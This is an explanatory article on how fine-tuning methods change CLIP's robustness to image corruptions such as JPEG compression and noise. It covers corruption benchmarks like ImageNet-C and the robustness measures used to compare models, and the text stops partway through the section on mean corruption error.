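# How Fine-Tuning Changes CLIP's Robustness to Image Corruptions

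## CLIP, fine-tuning and the kinds of image shift

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. It has two neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The model can sort photographs into categories using only the categories' names. To make it more accurate at a particular task, people often fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled images for that task. Fine-tuning also changes how well the model handles images that differ from those in the new training set.

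Suppose a nature reserve fine-tunes CLIP to count wading birds, using several thousand sharp photographs labelled heron, egret or stork. The model does well on held-out photographs from the same cameras. Then the reserve switches to a cheap mobile connection, and the camera software starts compressing every picture heavily before sending it. JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks and rounds the frequency components of each, so fine feather detail disappears and the edges of the blocks begin to show. A filter that brightens the dusk pictures also makes them grainy. A person can still recognise a heron in these files, but the fine-tuned model may not, and it may do better or worse on them than the original CLIP. JPEG compression is widely used online because it cuts communication costs, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common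 Perturbations*.

### Contrastive pretraining

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector called an embedding. The image encoder is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer, which treats the image as a sequence of patches. The text encoder is also a transformer. Each encoder ends with a linear projection into a shared space, and the model rescales every embedding to length 1. The dot product of two embeddings is then their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions.

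Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe CLIP's training in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their captions. Each batch holds N = 32,768 image-caption pairs. The model computes the similarity between every image and every caption, which gives N × N, or about a billion, similarities. Training increases the similarities of the N true pairs and decreases the rest.

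Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption among the N candidates. A matching term uses the probability of the right image given each caption, and the full loss averages the two terms. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities, with smaller values making small differences matter more. CLIP learns τ along with its weights, starting from the equivalent of 0.07, and Radford and colleagues kept it from falling below 0.01.

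Radford and colleagues altered CLIP's training images only by resizing them and taking a random square crop. They did not deliberately add noise or blur, so any grainy or badly compressed pictures in the pretraining data came that way from the web.

### The zero-shot classifier

The pairing task adapts easily to classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a heron". The text encoder embeds the captions, and the image encoder embeds the photograph. The model divides the similarity between the photograph and each caption by τ, then converts the results into probabilities with the softmax, the same exponential formula as above. It predicts the class with the highest probability.

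Here is the reserve's task for a sharp photograph of a heron and then for a heavily compressed copy of it, with invented similarities and τ = 0.01.

| Caption | Similarity, sharp | Probability, sharp | Similarity, compressed | Probability, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a heron | 0.280 | 95.2% | 0.240 | 37.5% |
| a photo of an egret | 0.250 | 4.7% | 0.245 | 61.8% |
| a photo of a stork | 0.210 | 0.1% | 0.200 | 0.7% |

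For the sharp photograph, "heron" leads by only 0.03 in similarity, but the low temperature turns that lead into near certainty. At τ = 0.07, the same similarities would give "heron" just 49.5%. Compression moves the image's embedding but not the three caption embeddings. The answer flips because the similarity to "heron" falls much further than the similarity to "egret". Had all three similarities fallen by 0.04, the probabilities would not have changed. The direction of the embedding's shift therefore matters as well as its size, so a large shift can be harmless and a small one can change the answer.

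"Zero-shot" means that the model has seen no labelled examples of the task. Radford and colleagues use the term for unseen datasets, not unseen kinds of object, so CLIP can classify herons zero-shot even though it has almost certainly seen herons before. Users put each class name into a sentence because a bare name can be ambiguous (ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine) and because single-word captions were rare in the pretraining data. They often average the embeddings of several sentences per class.

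The caption embeddings only need to be computed once. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) stacks them as the columns of a matrix W, so that the scores for an image x are $g(x)^\top W$, where g is the image encoder. The zero-shot model is therefore a linear classifier on top of an image encoder, whose weights come from the caption embeddings. Most ways of adapting CLIP involve choosing which parts of this expression to train.

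### What each method of adaptation changes

A linear probe keeps g fixed and trains W on the labelled images by minimising cross-entropy (the negative log of the probability given to the correct label). Full fine-tuning minimises the same loss but also updates every weight in g. Wortsman and colleagues' version does not use the text encoder once training begins.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, sits between the two. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, where storing a fully retrained copy for each task is expensive. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it, so that the layer computes with

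$$W_0 + BA$$

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. For a matrix of 768 by 768, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers; LoRA with r = 2 adjusts 3,072. B starts at zero, so the model begins training as an exact copy of the pretrained one, and afterwards the user can add BA into $W_0$ and run the model at its old speed. Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, brought the method to CLIP with rank 2. They adapt the query, key and value matrices, which govern how much each patch or word draws on the others, in every layer of both encoders.

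Prompt learning changes the captions. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the class name but replaces the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors, 16 by default, instead of relying on a manual search for better wording. Gradients pass back through the text encoder but update only these vectors, so every pretrained weight stays fixed.

Adapters are small new layers. *CLIP-Adapter* (2021) places two linear layers after the frozen encoders to transform the final embedding. It then blends the result with the original embedding in a fixed ratio, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

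| Method | What training changes | Does the image encoder's output for a given photograph change? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The classifier matrix W | No |
| Full fine-tuning | All of the image encoder, and W | Yes |
| LoRA | Low-rank corrections to chosen matrices | Yes, if they include the image encoder's |
| Learned text prompts | A few input vectors of the text encoder | No |
| CLIP-Adapter | New layers after the encoders | No, though the new layers then transform it |

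The last column is the one to keep in mind for corruption. If the image encoder is frozen, compressing a photograph moves its embedding by exactly as much after adaptation as before. A linear probe or a learned text prompt can only redraw the boundaries between classes around those embeddings, and if compression has already erased the difference between a heron and an egret in the embedding, no boundary brings it back. Full fine-tuning and LoRA can change how far a corruption moves the embedding, and nothing in the method guarantees that the change is for the better. (The labels are looser than the table makes them look. Zanella and Ben Ayed also count as prompt tuning some methods that insert trainable vectors into the image encoder, and those do change its output without touching a pretrained weight.)

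### Corruption, natural shift and adversarial perturbation

A corruption is a degradation that an algorithm applies to an image independently of any model and without changing the correct label. Liu and colleagues write it as a function P(x, k), where x is the image and k sets the strength. For JPEG compression, k is the quality factor. Another corruption, speckle noise, is random noise that grows with the brightness of the pixel. ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption test set, contains ImageNet photographs altered by a standard list of corruptions.

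Under natural distribution shift, images differ in where they come from or what they show, and nobody has altered them after capture. ObjectNet has household objects in unusual scenes, and ImageNet Sketch has drawings instead of photographs. These differences have no formula or strength setting, which makes them harder to study. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) take the view that this also makes them indispensable to any full measure of robustness.

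An adversarial perturbation is an alteration that someone computes against a particular model. The attacker looks for the change δ, within a size limit ε, that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \text{loss}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here f is the model and y is the correct label. One of the limits Taori and colleagues set allows each pixel to change by at most 2 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. Random noise of that size has no particular direction, whereas an attacker uses the model's gradients to find the direction that most harms its predictions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, also distinguishes common corruptions from worst-case ones.

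Papers use these terms differently. Taori and colleagues group adversarial examples and corruptions together as "synthetic" shift, while Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) test CLIP on the two separately in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. Separating them seems better, since an average over both would combine accidental image damage with deliberate attacks.

Messaging services can recompress and shrink the photographs sent through them. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) found that WhatsApp applied new JPEG compression to every image and shrank any whose longer side exceeded 1,600 pixels. *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) also found recompression on most of the platforms it examined. WhatsApp has since added an HD option. iDownloadBlog found that this option kept a 12-megapixel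 photograph at full resolution, while the standard setting still shrank it. HD photographs still undergo some compression, according to Laptop Mag's *You can send HD photos on WhatsApp now*.

Such a photograph fits neither of Taori and colleagues' definitions. Their natural shifts use only unmodified images, and this one has been recompressed. Their synthetic shifts use modifications made specifically to test robustness, which is not why WhatsApp compresses photos. The sensible solution is to classify the image by what happened to the file, regardless of motive, so recompression counts as a corruption. "Clean" is then a relative term. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that the images in existing datasets have already been processed, so any corruption a researcher adds comes on top of an older one.

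### Three test conditions

The reserve could test its fine-tuned model on corrupted images from its own task by compressing the photographs it held out. It could then compare the model's answers on each compressed photograph and its original. Both show the same bird in the same pose, so any change in the answer must come from the compression.

A test could also use clean images from another source, such as sharp photographs from a wetland on another continent, with different vegetation and cameras at a different height. These images have no matching counterparts, so a drop in accuracy might reflect the new backgrounds or birds that are harder to tell apart.

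The images could also be both corrupted and from another source, like phone pictures that visitors forward through a messaging app. This is probably closest to what many deployed models receive. A more controlled test compresses the other wetland's sharp photographs, so that the effects of compression and the new source can be measured separately and together.

Good performance on the reserve's own compressed images is weak evidence of good performance at the other wetland, because compression and a change of location disrupt different cues. Suppose that nearly all the herons in the training photographs stood in reeds and nearly all the egrets on open mud, and that fine-tuning taught the model to tell them apart by the background. Reeds and mud stay fairly recognizable under heavy compression, so the model passes the compression test, but it fails at a wetland where herons stand on mud. A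 model that relies on the fine texture of the plumage would fail the compression test, because JPEG rounding wipes out that texture, but would pass at the other wetland, because the texture is the same on every continent.

Compression can also become a cue. If the staff had received the heron photographs through a messaging app and the egret photographs straight from a camera, traces of compression would predict the label, and a model could learn to use them. That model could be very accurate on held-back photographs with the same history but classify compressed egrets as herons. Ramos and colleagues study this kind of entanglement between what an image shows and how software processed it.

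There is some evidence that the gap between the tests is real. Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet classifiers, all older than CLIP, and often found little or no carry-over from synthetic robustness to natural robustness. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied how strongly fine-tuned CLIP models favoured simple functions of the image. The models performed best on corrupted images with less added bias than worked best on images from other distributions. One explanation the paper offers is that corruptions spread over a wider range of spatial frequencies than clean images do.

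A model that passes both separate tests may still fail the combined one. Suppose a heron photograph's similarity to "heron" exceeds its similarity to "egret" by 0.03, and mild compression and an unfamiliar background each reduce that lead by 0.02. Either alone leaves "heron" ahead by 0.01, but if the losses add, the two together put "egret" ahead by 0.01. The losses may not add so simply. If compression and background damage the same cue, the second does little further harm. If each removes the cue the model would have used to compensate for the other, the combined loss is larger than the sum. Only a test on images with both problems can distinguish these cases.

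## How corruption test sets are built

Researchers build a corruption test set by running labelled photographs through algorithms that degrade them. The degraded images keep their original labels. The researchers choose the algorithms, how severe each corruption is, the image size at which to apply it and the format in which to save the result. Even the image size and file format can change a model's score.

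### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the ImageNet validation set, which holds 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 corruptions from four families to every photograph, at five levels of severity. This produced 75 corrupted copies of each photograph, or 3.75 million images in total.

| Family | Corruptions | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
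| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Changes pixel values at random |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Averages nearby pixels, and for glass also shuffles them |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Lays snow, ice or fog over the picture, or brightens it |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Flattens, warps, coarsens or compresses the picture |

The settings in this section come from yamle, a Python package that includes a copy of the public code adapted to several image sizes. Some of the algorithms are cruder than their names suggest. Frost blends a photograph of ice crystals over the picture. Zoom blur averages the picture with enlarged copies of itself, the largest about 10% bigger at severity 1 and 30% bigger at severity 5. Pixelation shrinks the picture to 60% of its width at severity 1, or 25% at severity 5, and then enlarges it again.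 Several corruptions are also partly random, so two pictures at the same severity are damaged differently. For instance, motion blur runs in a random direction, and every picture gets its own fog pattern.

Severity 3 of one corruption is not as hard as severity 3 of another. AlexNet, the 2012 convolutional network that serves as the benchmark's baseline, misclassifies 43.5% of clean images. Averaged over the five severities, its error is 56.5% under brightness, 60.7% under JPEG compression and 92.3% under impulse noise. (The benchmark's summary score, mean corruption error, adjusts for these differences.)

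Hendrycks and Dietterich also made one extra corruption for each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate. Saturate removes most of the colour from the picture at severities 1 and 2 but exaggerates it from severity 3 upwards, so a model might well find severity 2 harder than severity 3.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same recipes, with gentler settings, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels square and fall into ten classes. According to the description of the download, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the first 10,000 images in each file are at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are at severity 5. The loader in detectors, another Python package, lists 19 corruptions alphabetically, with the extra four mixed in among the standard 15. Averaging over all 19 gives a different number from averaging over the 15, and people may report either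 one as accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

### The rule on unseen corruptions

Models should not be trained on the corruptions used to test them. In an early draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich banned training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. They offered the four extra corruptions for training or validation before the final test. In the 2019 paper, they only discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does it to state so clearly. They allow other distortions, such as uniform noise, along with ordinary cropping and mirroring, and describe the four extra corruptions as validation corruptions.

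Models tested on ImageNet-C should not be trained on its 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles kinds of damage it hasn't seen, as people can with a new Instagram filter. Anyone could raise a score by adding those corruptions to the training data, but the gain would probably not extend to other kinds of damage. When Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on a few of the ImageNet-C corruptions, they found some transfer, but the networks mostly became robust only to the corruptions they had trained on.

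The rule against training on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions allows any other training data, so it permits CLIP's pretraining on web images. But those 400 million images must include a great many that are blurred, grainy or badly compressed, and nobody has counted them. JPEG compression is probably the least novel of the 15 corruptions for CLIP, since so many web photographs are JPEGs, though few people would choose the very low quality settings that ImageNet-C uses. A good zero-shot score on ImageNet-C is therefore only weak evidence that CLIP generalises to corruptions absent from its training data. Comparing the zero-shot model with its own fine-tuned version is more reliable because both had the same pretraining, but the result still depends on whether the fine-tuning data or its augmentations contained the corruptions.

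### JPEG compression, step by step

JPEG begins by converting the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values. The brightness is a weighted sum:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Encoders usually then halve the resolution of the two colour channels, because people notice lost colour detail less than lost brightness detail.

Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels. A picture of 224×224 pixels has 784 such blocks in its brightness channel. The encoder subtracts 128 from every value, so that the values centre on zero, and applies the discrete cosine transform to each block:

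$$F(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v) \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here f(x, y) is the value at position (x, y) in the block, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. The transform turns the block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients. F(0, 0) is eight times the block's average, and the others measure cosine patterns that get finer as u and v grow. The transform is reversible, so up to this point the brightness channel has lost almost no information.

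Most of the loss comes from quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by an entry Q from an 8×8 table and rounds the result to a whole number. It stores that number, and the decoder multiplies it by Q again:

$$\hat{F} = Q \cdot \text{round}(F/Q)$$

For example, a coefficient of 37 might have a table entry of 16 at quality 50. Dividing gives 2.31, which rounds to 2, and the decoder restores 2 × 16 = 32. At quality 10 the entry is 80, so dividing gives 0.46, which rounds to 0, and the ripple disappears from the block.

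The quality factor q scales the whole table. The standard encoder multiplies the entries by 5000/q per cent when q is below 50, and by 200 − 2q per cent otherwise. Quality 50 therefore leaves the table unchanged, and quality 10 multiplies it by five. The next table shows what happens to the coefficient of 37 at each setting in both test sets.

| Severity | ImageNet-C quality | Table entry | 37 becomes | CIFAR-10-C quality | Table entry | 37 becomes |
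|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 32 | 32 | 80 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 18 | 44 | 44 | 65 | 11 | 33 |
| 3 | 15 | 53 | 53 | 58 | 13 | 39 |
| 4 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 50 | 16 | 32 |
| 5 | 7 | 114 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

As compression increases on ImageNet-C, the ripple overshoots to 53 at severity 3 and then vanishes at severity 4. The overshoot also explains why the edges of blocks become visible. If one block has a coefficient of 37 and its neighbour has 41, quality 10 turns them into 0 and 80, so a small difference between two patches of plumage becomes a large one. Compression damages fine detail most because the table has bigger entries for finer ripples. The entry for the finest diagonal ripple is 99 at quality 50 and 198 at quality 25, which is severity 1, so even there a coefficient below 99 rounds to zero.

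The harshest JPEG setting in CIFAR-10-C, quality 40, is milder than the gentlest in ImageNet-C, quality 25. Tiny ImageNet-C, which has 64-pixel images, runs from quality 65 down to 25. Milder settings make some sense for small images because a 32-pixel image has only 16 brightness blocks, each covering a large part of the object. Still, the quality that "JPEG at severity 3" refers to depends on the test set.

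### Speckle noise and the other noises

For the noise corruptions the code rescales pixel values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Speckle noise replaces a value x with

$$x' = x + x \cdot n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where n is a fresh draw from a Gaussian distribution. The added noise has standard deviation σx. At σ = 0.35, which is severity 3 in ImageNet-C, a pixel of 0.8 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.28. A pixel of 0.1 gets 0.035. The code draws n separately for red, green and blue, which makes the grain coloured.

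Gaussian noise uses x + n, without multiplying n by x, so the noise is equally strong in bright and dark pixels. Shot noise imitates a sensor that counts individual particles of light. The code draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean cx and divides it by c, which gives a standard deviation of √(x/c). A lower c simulates fewer particles and produces rougher grain. Impulse noise replaces a fraction p of the values with 0 or 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, as a faulty transmission might.

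| Severity | Speckle σ | Speckle σ (CIFAR-10-C) | Gaussian σ | Shot c | Impulse p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 60 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 25 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 12 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 5 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 3 | 27% |

(All columns are for ImageNet-C except the one marked otherwise.)

At severity 3, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.18 on every pixel, while shot noise has a standard deviation of 0.26 on a pixel of 0.8 and 0.09 on a pixel of 0.1. Between those two pixels, speckle noise differs by a factor of eight, shot noise by a factor of about three, and Gaussian noise not at all. These figures describe the noise before the code clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping matters for bright pixels because, with speckle noise at σ = 0.35, about a quarter of the values that started at 0.8 would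 exceed 1 and be reduced to 1.

Speckle noise is therefore strongest on a sunlit white egret and barely visible on the shaded reeds behind it. It would poorly imitate the grain in the reserve's dusk photographs, where most pixels are dark. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest Gaussian noise for low light, and shot noise is also a reasonable choice.

Random noise can change an image's pixel values substantially while causing few classification errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08, the severity 1 setting, to a photograph of a panda. The distance between the original and a typical noisy copy, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, was about 31, yet an ImageNet classifier mistook only 0.1% of the copies for a miniature poodle. An adversarial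 perturbation of length 0.189 caused the same mistake. Researchers therefore can't judge how hard a test will be from the noise setting alone and have to run models on it.

### Saving to disk or corrupting in memory

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs. An image in the Gaussian noise folder therefore has a little JPEG damage on top of the noise. An image in the JPEG folder was compressed three times, first when the photograph was originally stored, then as the test corruption, and again on saving. CIFAR-10-C stores its pixel values as arrays, which avoids the final compression.

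The alternative is to load clean photographs and corrupt them in memory just before passing them to the model. The choice matters because JPEG compression can significantly affect accuracy, as Taori and colleagues note, citing Ford and colleagues.

Judging from the code, the contrast and fog corruptions could be especially sensitive to the extra compression. At severity 1, the contrast corruption multiplies every pixel's deviation from the average by 0.4. Fog adds a pattern and then rescales the picture, which at severity 1 also multiplies the original content by 0.4 if the photograph's brightest value is 1. Suppose the light compression has a table entry of 5. A coefficient of 5 in the clean photograph survives because 5/5 rounds to 1, but the loss of contrast reduces the coefficient to 2, and 2/5 rounds to 0. In principle, a model could have compensated for the low contrast when the detail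 was only fainter, but the saved file no longer contains that detail.

Taori and colleagues tested both versions. Their list of 38 entries includes 18 corruptions twice, once in memory and once from the published files, plus greyscale in memory only and glass blur from the files only. They wrote their own fast implementations for the in-memory versions, so a difference between the two could come from the code as well as from the compression.

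The main argument for using the saved files is that laboratories may corrupt images with slightly different code. For example, yamle's developers rewrote the motion blur to avoid depending on another library. Corrupting images in memory also draws new noise on each run. In the notes that accompany the download, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the saved files because every model is then tested on exactly the same images. The saved files are the right choice for comparing a new model with published scores, but a poor one for finding out what noise alone does to a model. A researcher who needs to do both could corrupt the images once and save them in a lossless format, which takes more disk space.

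A comparison of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP must at least test both models in the same way. If a paper copies the zero-shot score from earlier work that used the saved files but tests its own model on images corrupted in memory, part of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning may come from the lack of JPEG damage in those images.

### Corruption and resizing

ImageNet-C images are stored at 224 pixels square, the input size of most CLIP models. The benchmark's code shrinks and crops each photograph before corrupting it. Outside the benchmark, a camera or an app usually corrupts a large image first, and the model's preprocessing software shrinks it later.

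If the reserve's cameras take pictures of 4,000×3,000 pixels, the software shrinks each one by a factor of about 13 to reach a height of 224. A JPEG block 8 pixels wide ends up narrower than one pixel of the model's input, and its edges largely disappear. Averaging the roughly 13×13 pixels that fall into each new one would also reduce the standard deviation of independent Gaussian noise from 0.18 to about 0.013, far below severity 1. The same quality factor or noise level is therefore much harsher in ImageNet-C than in a high-resolution photograph.

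Some JPEG damage survives shrinking. At quality 10, the table entry for a block's average is 80, and since that coefficient is eight times the average, the average can only take values 10 steps apart on the scale of 0 to 255. A smooth evening sky turns into flat bands, and bands many blocks wide remain after the image is shrunk. To predict performance on its own pictures, a team should apply the corruption at the size where it actually occurs and then use the model's normal preprocessing.

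Cropping can matter as well as scaling. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (Ehrlich, 2021) describes work by Mandelli and colleagues on crops that misalign the JPEG blocks. In ImageNet-C, the blocks always start at the corner of the image, so they line up with the patches of a Vision Transformer when those patches are 16 or 32 pixels wide, as in several CLIP models. A photograph cropped after compression lacks this alignment, which might change a model's score.

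CIFAR-10-C images, by contrast, are only 32 pixels wide and CLIP needs 224, so the software enlarges each one to seven times its width after the corruption. An 8-pixel JPEG block grows to 56 pixels. Each noisy pixel spreads over an area about 7 pixels wide, which turns the fine grain of Gaussian noise into coarse blotches. The clean images also look blurred at this size, so even "clean" accuracy is measured on degraded images.

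In their 2018 draft, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that results on 32×32 images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones, but they gave no figures. In the 2019 paper, they replaced that passage with an announcement of CIFAR-10-C, which is popular because it is small and quick to run. Its images are enlarged for CLIP, which is one more reason to treat a ranking of methods on CIFAR-10-C as provisional until someone repeats the comparison on full-sized images.

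### When training resembles the test

A model can obey the rule on unseen corruptions and still train on images that look very much like them. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with one kind of augmentation each and tested them on motion blur. None had trained on motion blur, but those trained on overlaid shifted, sheared or rotated copies of each image did much better than the baseline. Several overlaid shifted copies look like a blur. Augmentations that changed only the colours did not help.

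To measure this resemblance, they passed clean and transformed copies of the same images through a trained network and recorded the average change in its last hidden layer:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big]$$

Here t is the transformation and $\hat f$ is the output of that layer. The distance from a set of augmentations to a corruption is the gap between the corruption's average f and the nearest f among many sampled augmentations. They used the nearest one because a few similar training images were enough to keep the error on a corruption low. When they trained with a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur as augmentations, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

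They computed this distance for 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations and trained a model on each. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so closer augmentations tended to give lower error. Brightness was an exception. The models were small convolutional networks trained from scratch, and the effect could be stronger or weaker in fine-tuned CLIP.

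The extra set does not solve the problem because, as Mintun and colleagues point out, its corruptions are too similar to the standard 15 to serve as an independent check. Speckle noise is the obvious example. Rusak, Schott and colleagues, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), found that training on Gaussian and speckle noise generalises surprisingly well. Ordinary augmentation recipes also overlap with the test. AutoAugment, which is widely used, includes contrast changes. If a team fine-tunes CLIP with such a recipe and the contrast score improves, the improvement may come from the augmentation rather than the fine-tuning method.

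### Newer corruptions

Mintun and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-C-bar, to find out how much of the progress on ImageNet-C depended on this resemblance. They wrote 30 new corruptions and used the same kind of network features to select the 10 that differed most from ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles, Perlin noise and concentric sine waves. They set the severities so that a model trained with only default augmentation would perform about as well on the new set as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed this procedure before looking at results for other augmentation methods. They applied all the corruptions in memory. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50 classifiers.

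| Training augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, beats the default by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new set. AugMix, which blends several differently distorted copies of an image, keeps more of its advantage, which falls from 8.9 points to 5.3. ImageNet-C alone could not have distinguished the two methods. Five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent decline, which supports the view that the new set is not simply harder.

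Results on the new set also depend on which corruptions it happens to include. Without two of its ten, blue noise and checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for the default. Blue noise seems out of place because it resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues concede that their distance measure may have failed there. Checkerboard is also a pattern that few cameras produce. ImageNet-C-bar is good for checking whether a gain extends beyond the familiar corruptions, but the reserve would not learn much about its own pictures from a high score on it.

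*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) focuses on realism instead. Most ImageNet-C corruptions ignore depth. ImageNet-C's fog dims a heron 20 metres away and the reeds 100 metres away by the same factor, and adds a pattern unrelated to distance. In real fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance. If that share is $e^{-0.02d}$ at d metres, 67% of the heron's light arrives but only 14% of the reeds'. The heron stays fairly clear while its background fades, which might make the bird easier to recognise.

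Effects of this kind require the distance to everything in the scene. Some datasets include the full geometry of each scene, but ImageNet does not, so *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* uses depth estimates from MiDaS, a neural network that predicts distance from a single picture. With these it can add fog that depends on distance, or blur either the near or the far part of a scene as a badly focused lens would. The results look physically plausible, but mistakes in the depth estimates cause mistakes in the images. If MiDaS places a thin grey heron at the same depth as the reeds behind it, the heron will get as much fog as the reeds.

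## How robustness is measured, and why measures disagree

Testing a model on ImageNet-C produces 75 accuracies, one for each corruption at each severity, plus one for the clean images. Researchers combine these into a single score in several ways, and the ranking of two models can depend on which way they use. This is especially likely when comparing zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP, because fine-tuning changes clean accuracy as well as the response to corruption.

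### Accuracy, drop and share retained

The plainest score is the average accuracy on corrupted images,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(f) = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{Acc}_{c,s}(f)$$

where $\text{Acc}_{c,s}(f)$ is the accuracy of model f on corruption c at severity s. Subtracting this average from clean accuracy gives the drop. Dividing it by clean accuracy gives the share of clean accuracy that the model retains.

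Hypothetical model A classifies 65% of clean images and 40% of corrupted images correctly, and hypothetical model B classifies 85% and 58% correctly. In this example, ordinary models with A's clean accuracy get 35% of the corrupted images right, and those with B's get 62%. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on corrupted images minus the accuracy expected of ordinary models with the same clean accuracy.

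| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 40% | 58% | B |
| Drop from clean accuracy | 25 points | 27 points | A |
| Share of clean accuracy retained | 62% | 68% | B |
| Effective robustness | +5 points | −4 points | A |

B is the better choice of the two. If a fraction p of the incoming images is corrupted, A classifies 65 − 25p per cent of them correctly and B classifies 85 − 27p per cent correctly, so B leads by at least 18 percentage points for any p.

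The drop is the amount of accuracy a team would gain by fixing its pictures. If the nature reserve could get uncompressed files from its cameras, it would gain 25 points with A and 27 with B. The share retained is more useful for comparing tasks of different difficulty, since losing 10 points from 90% is much less serious than losing 10 from 20%. But it counts lucky guesses as retained performance. With three species of bird, random guessing gets 33%, so A's 40% is close to useless even though A kept 62% of its clean accuracy.

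Effective robustness matters mostly to people who develop training methods, because they want to know whether a method helps with corrupted images in particular or just makes the model more accurate overall.

Suppose A is zero-shot CLIP and B is the same model after fine-tuning. One paper could report that fine-tuning raised accuracy on corrupted images by 18 points, and another that it lowered effective robustness from +5 to −4. Both would be correct, but they would seem to contradict each other if the first simply called the fine-tuned model "more robust" and the second called it "less robust".

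### Mean corruption error

To adjust for the unequal difficulty of the corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates E over the five severities of a corruption and divide by AlexNet's total:

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

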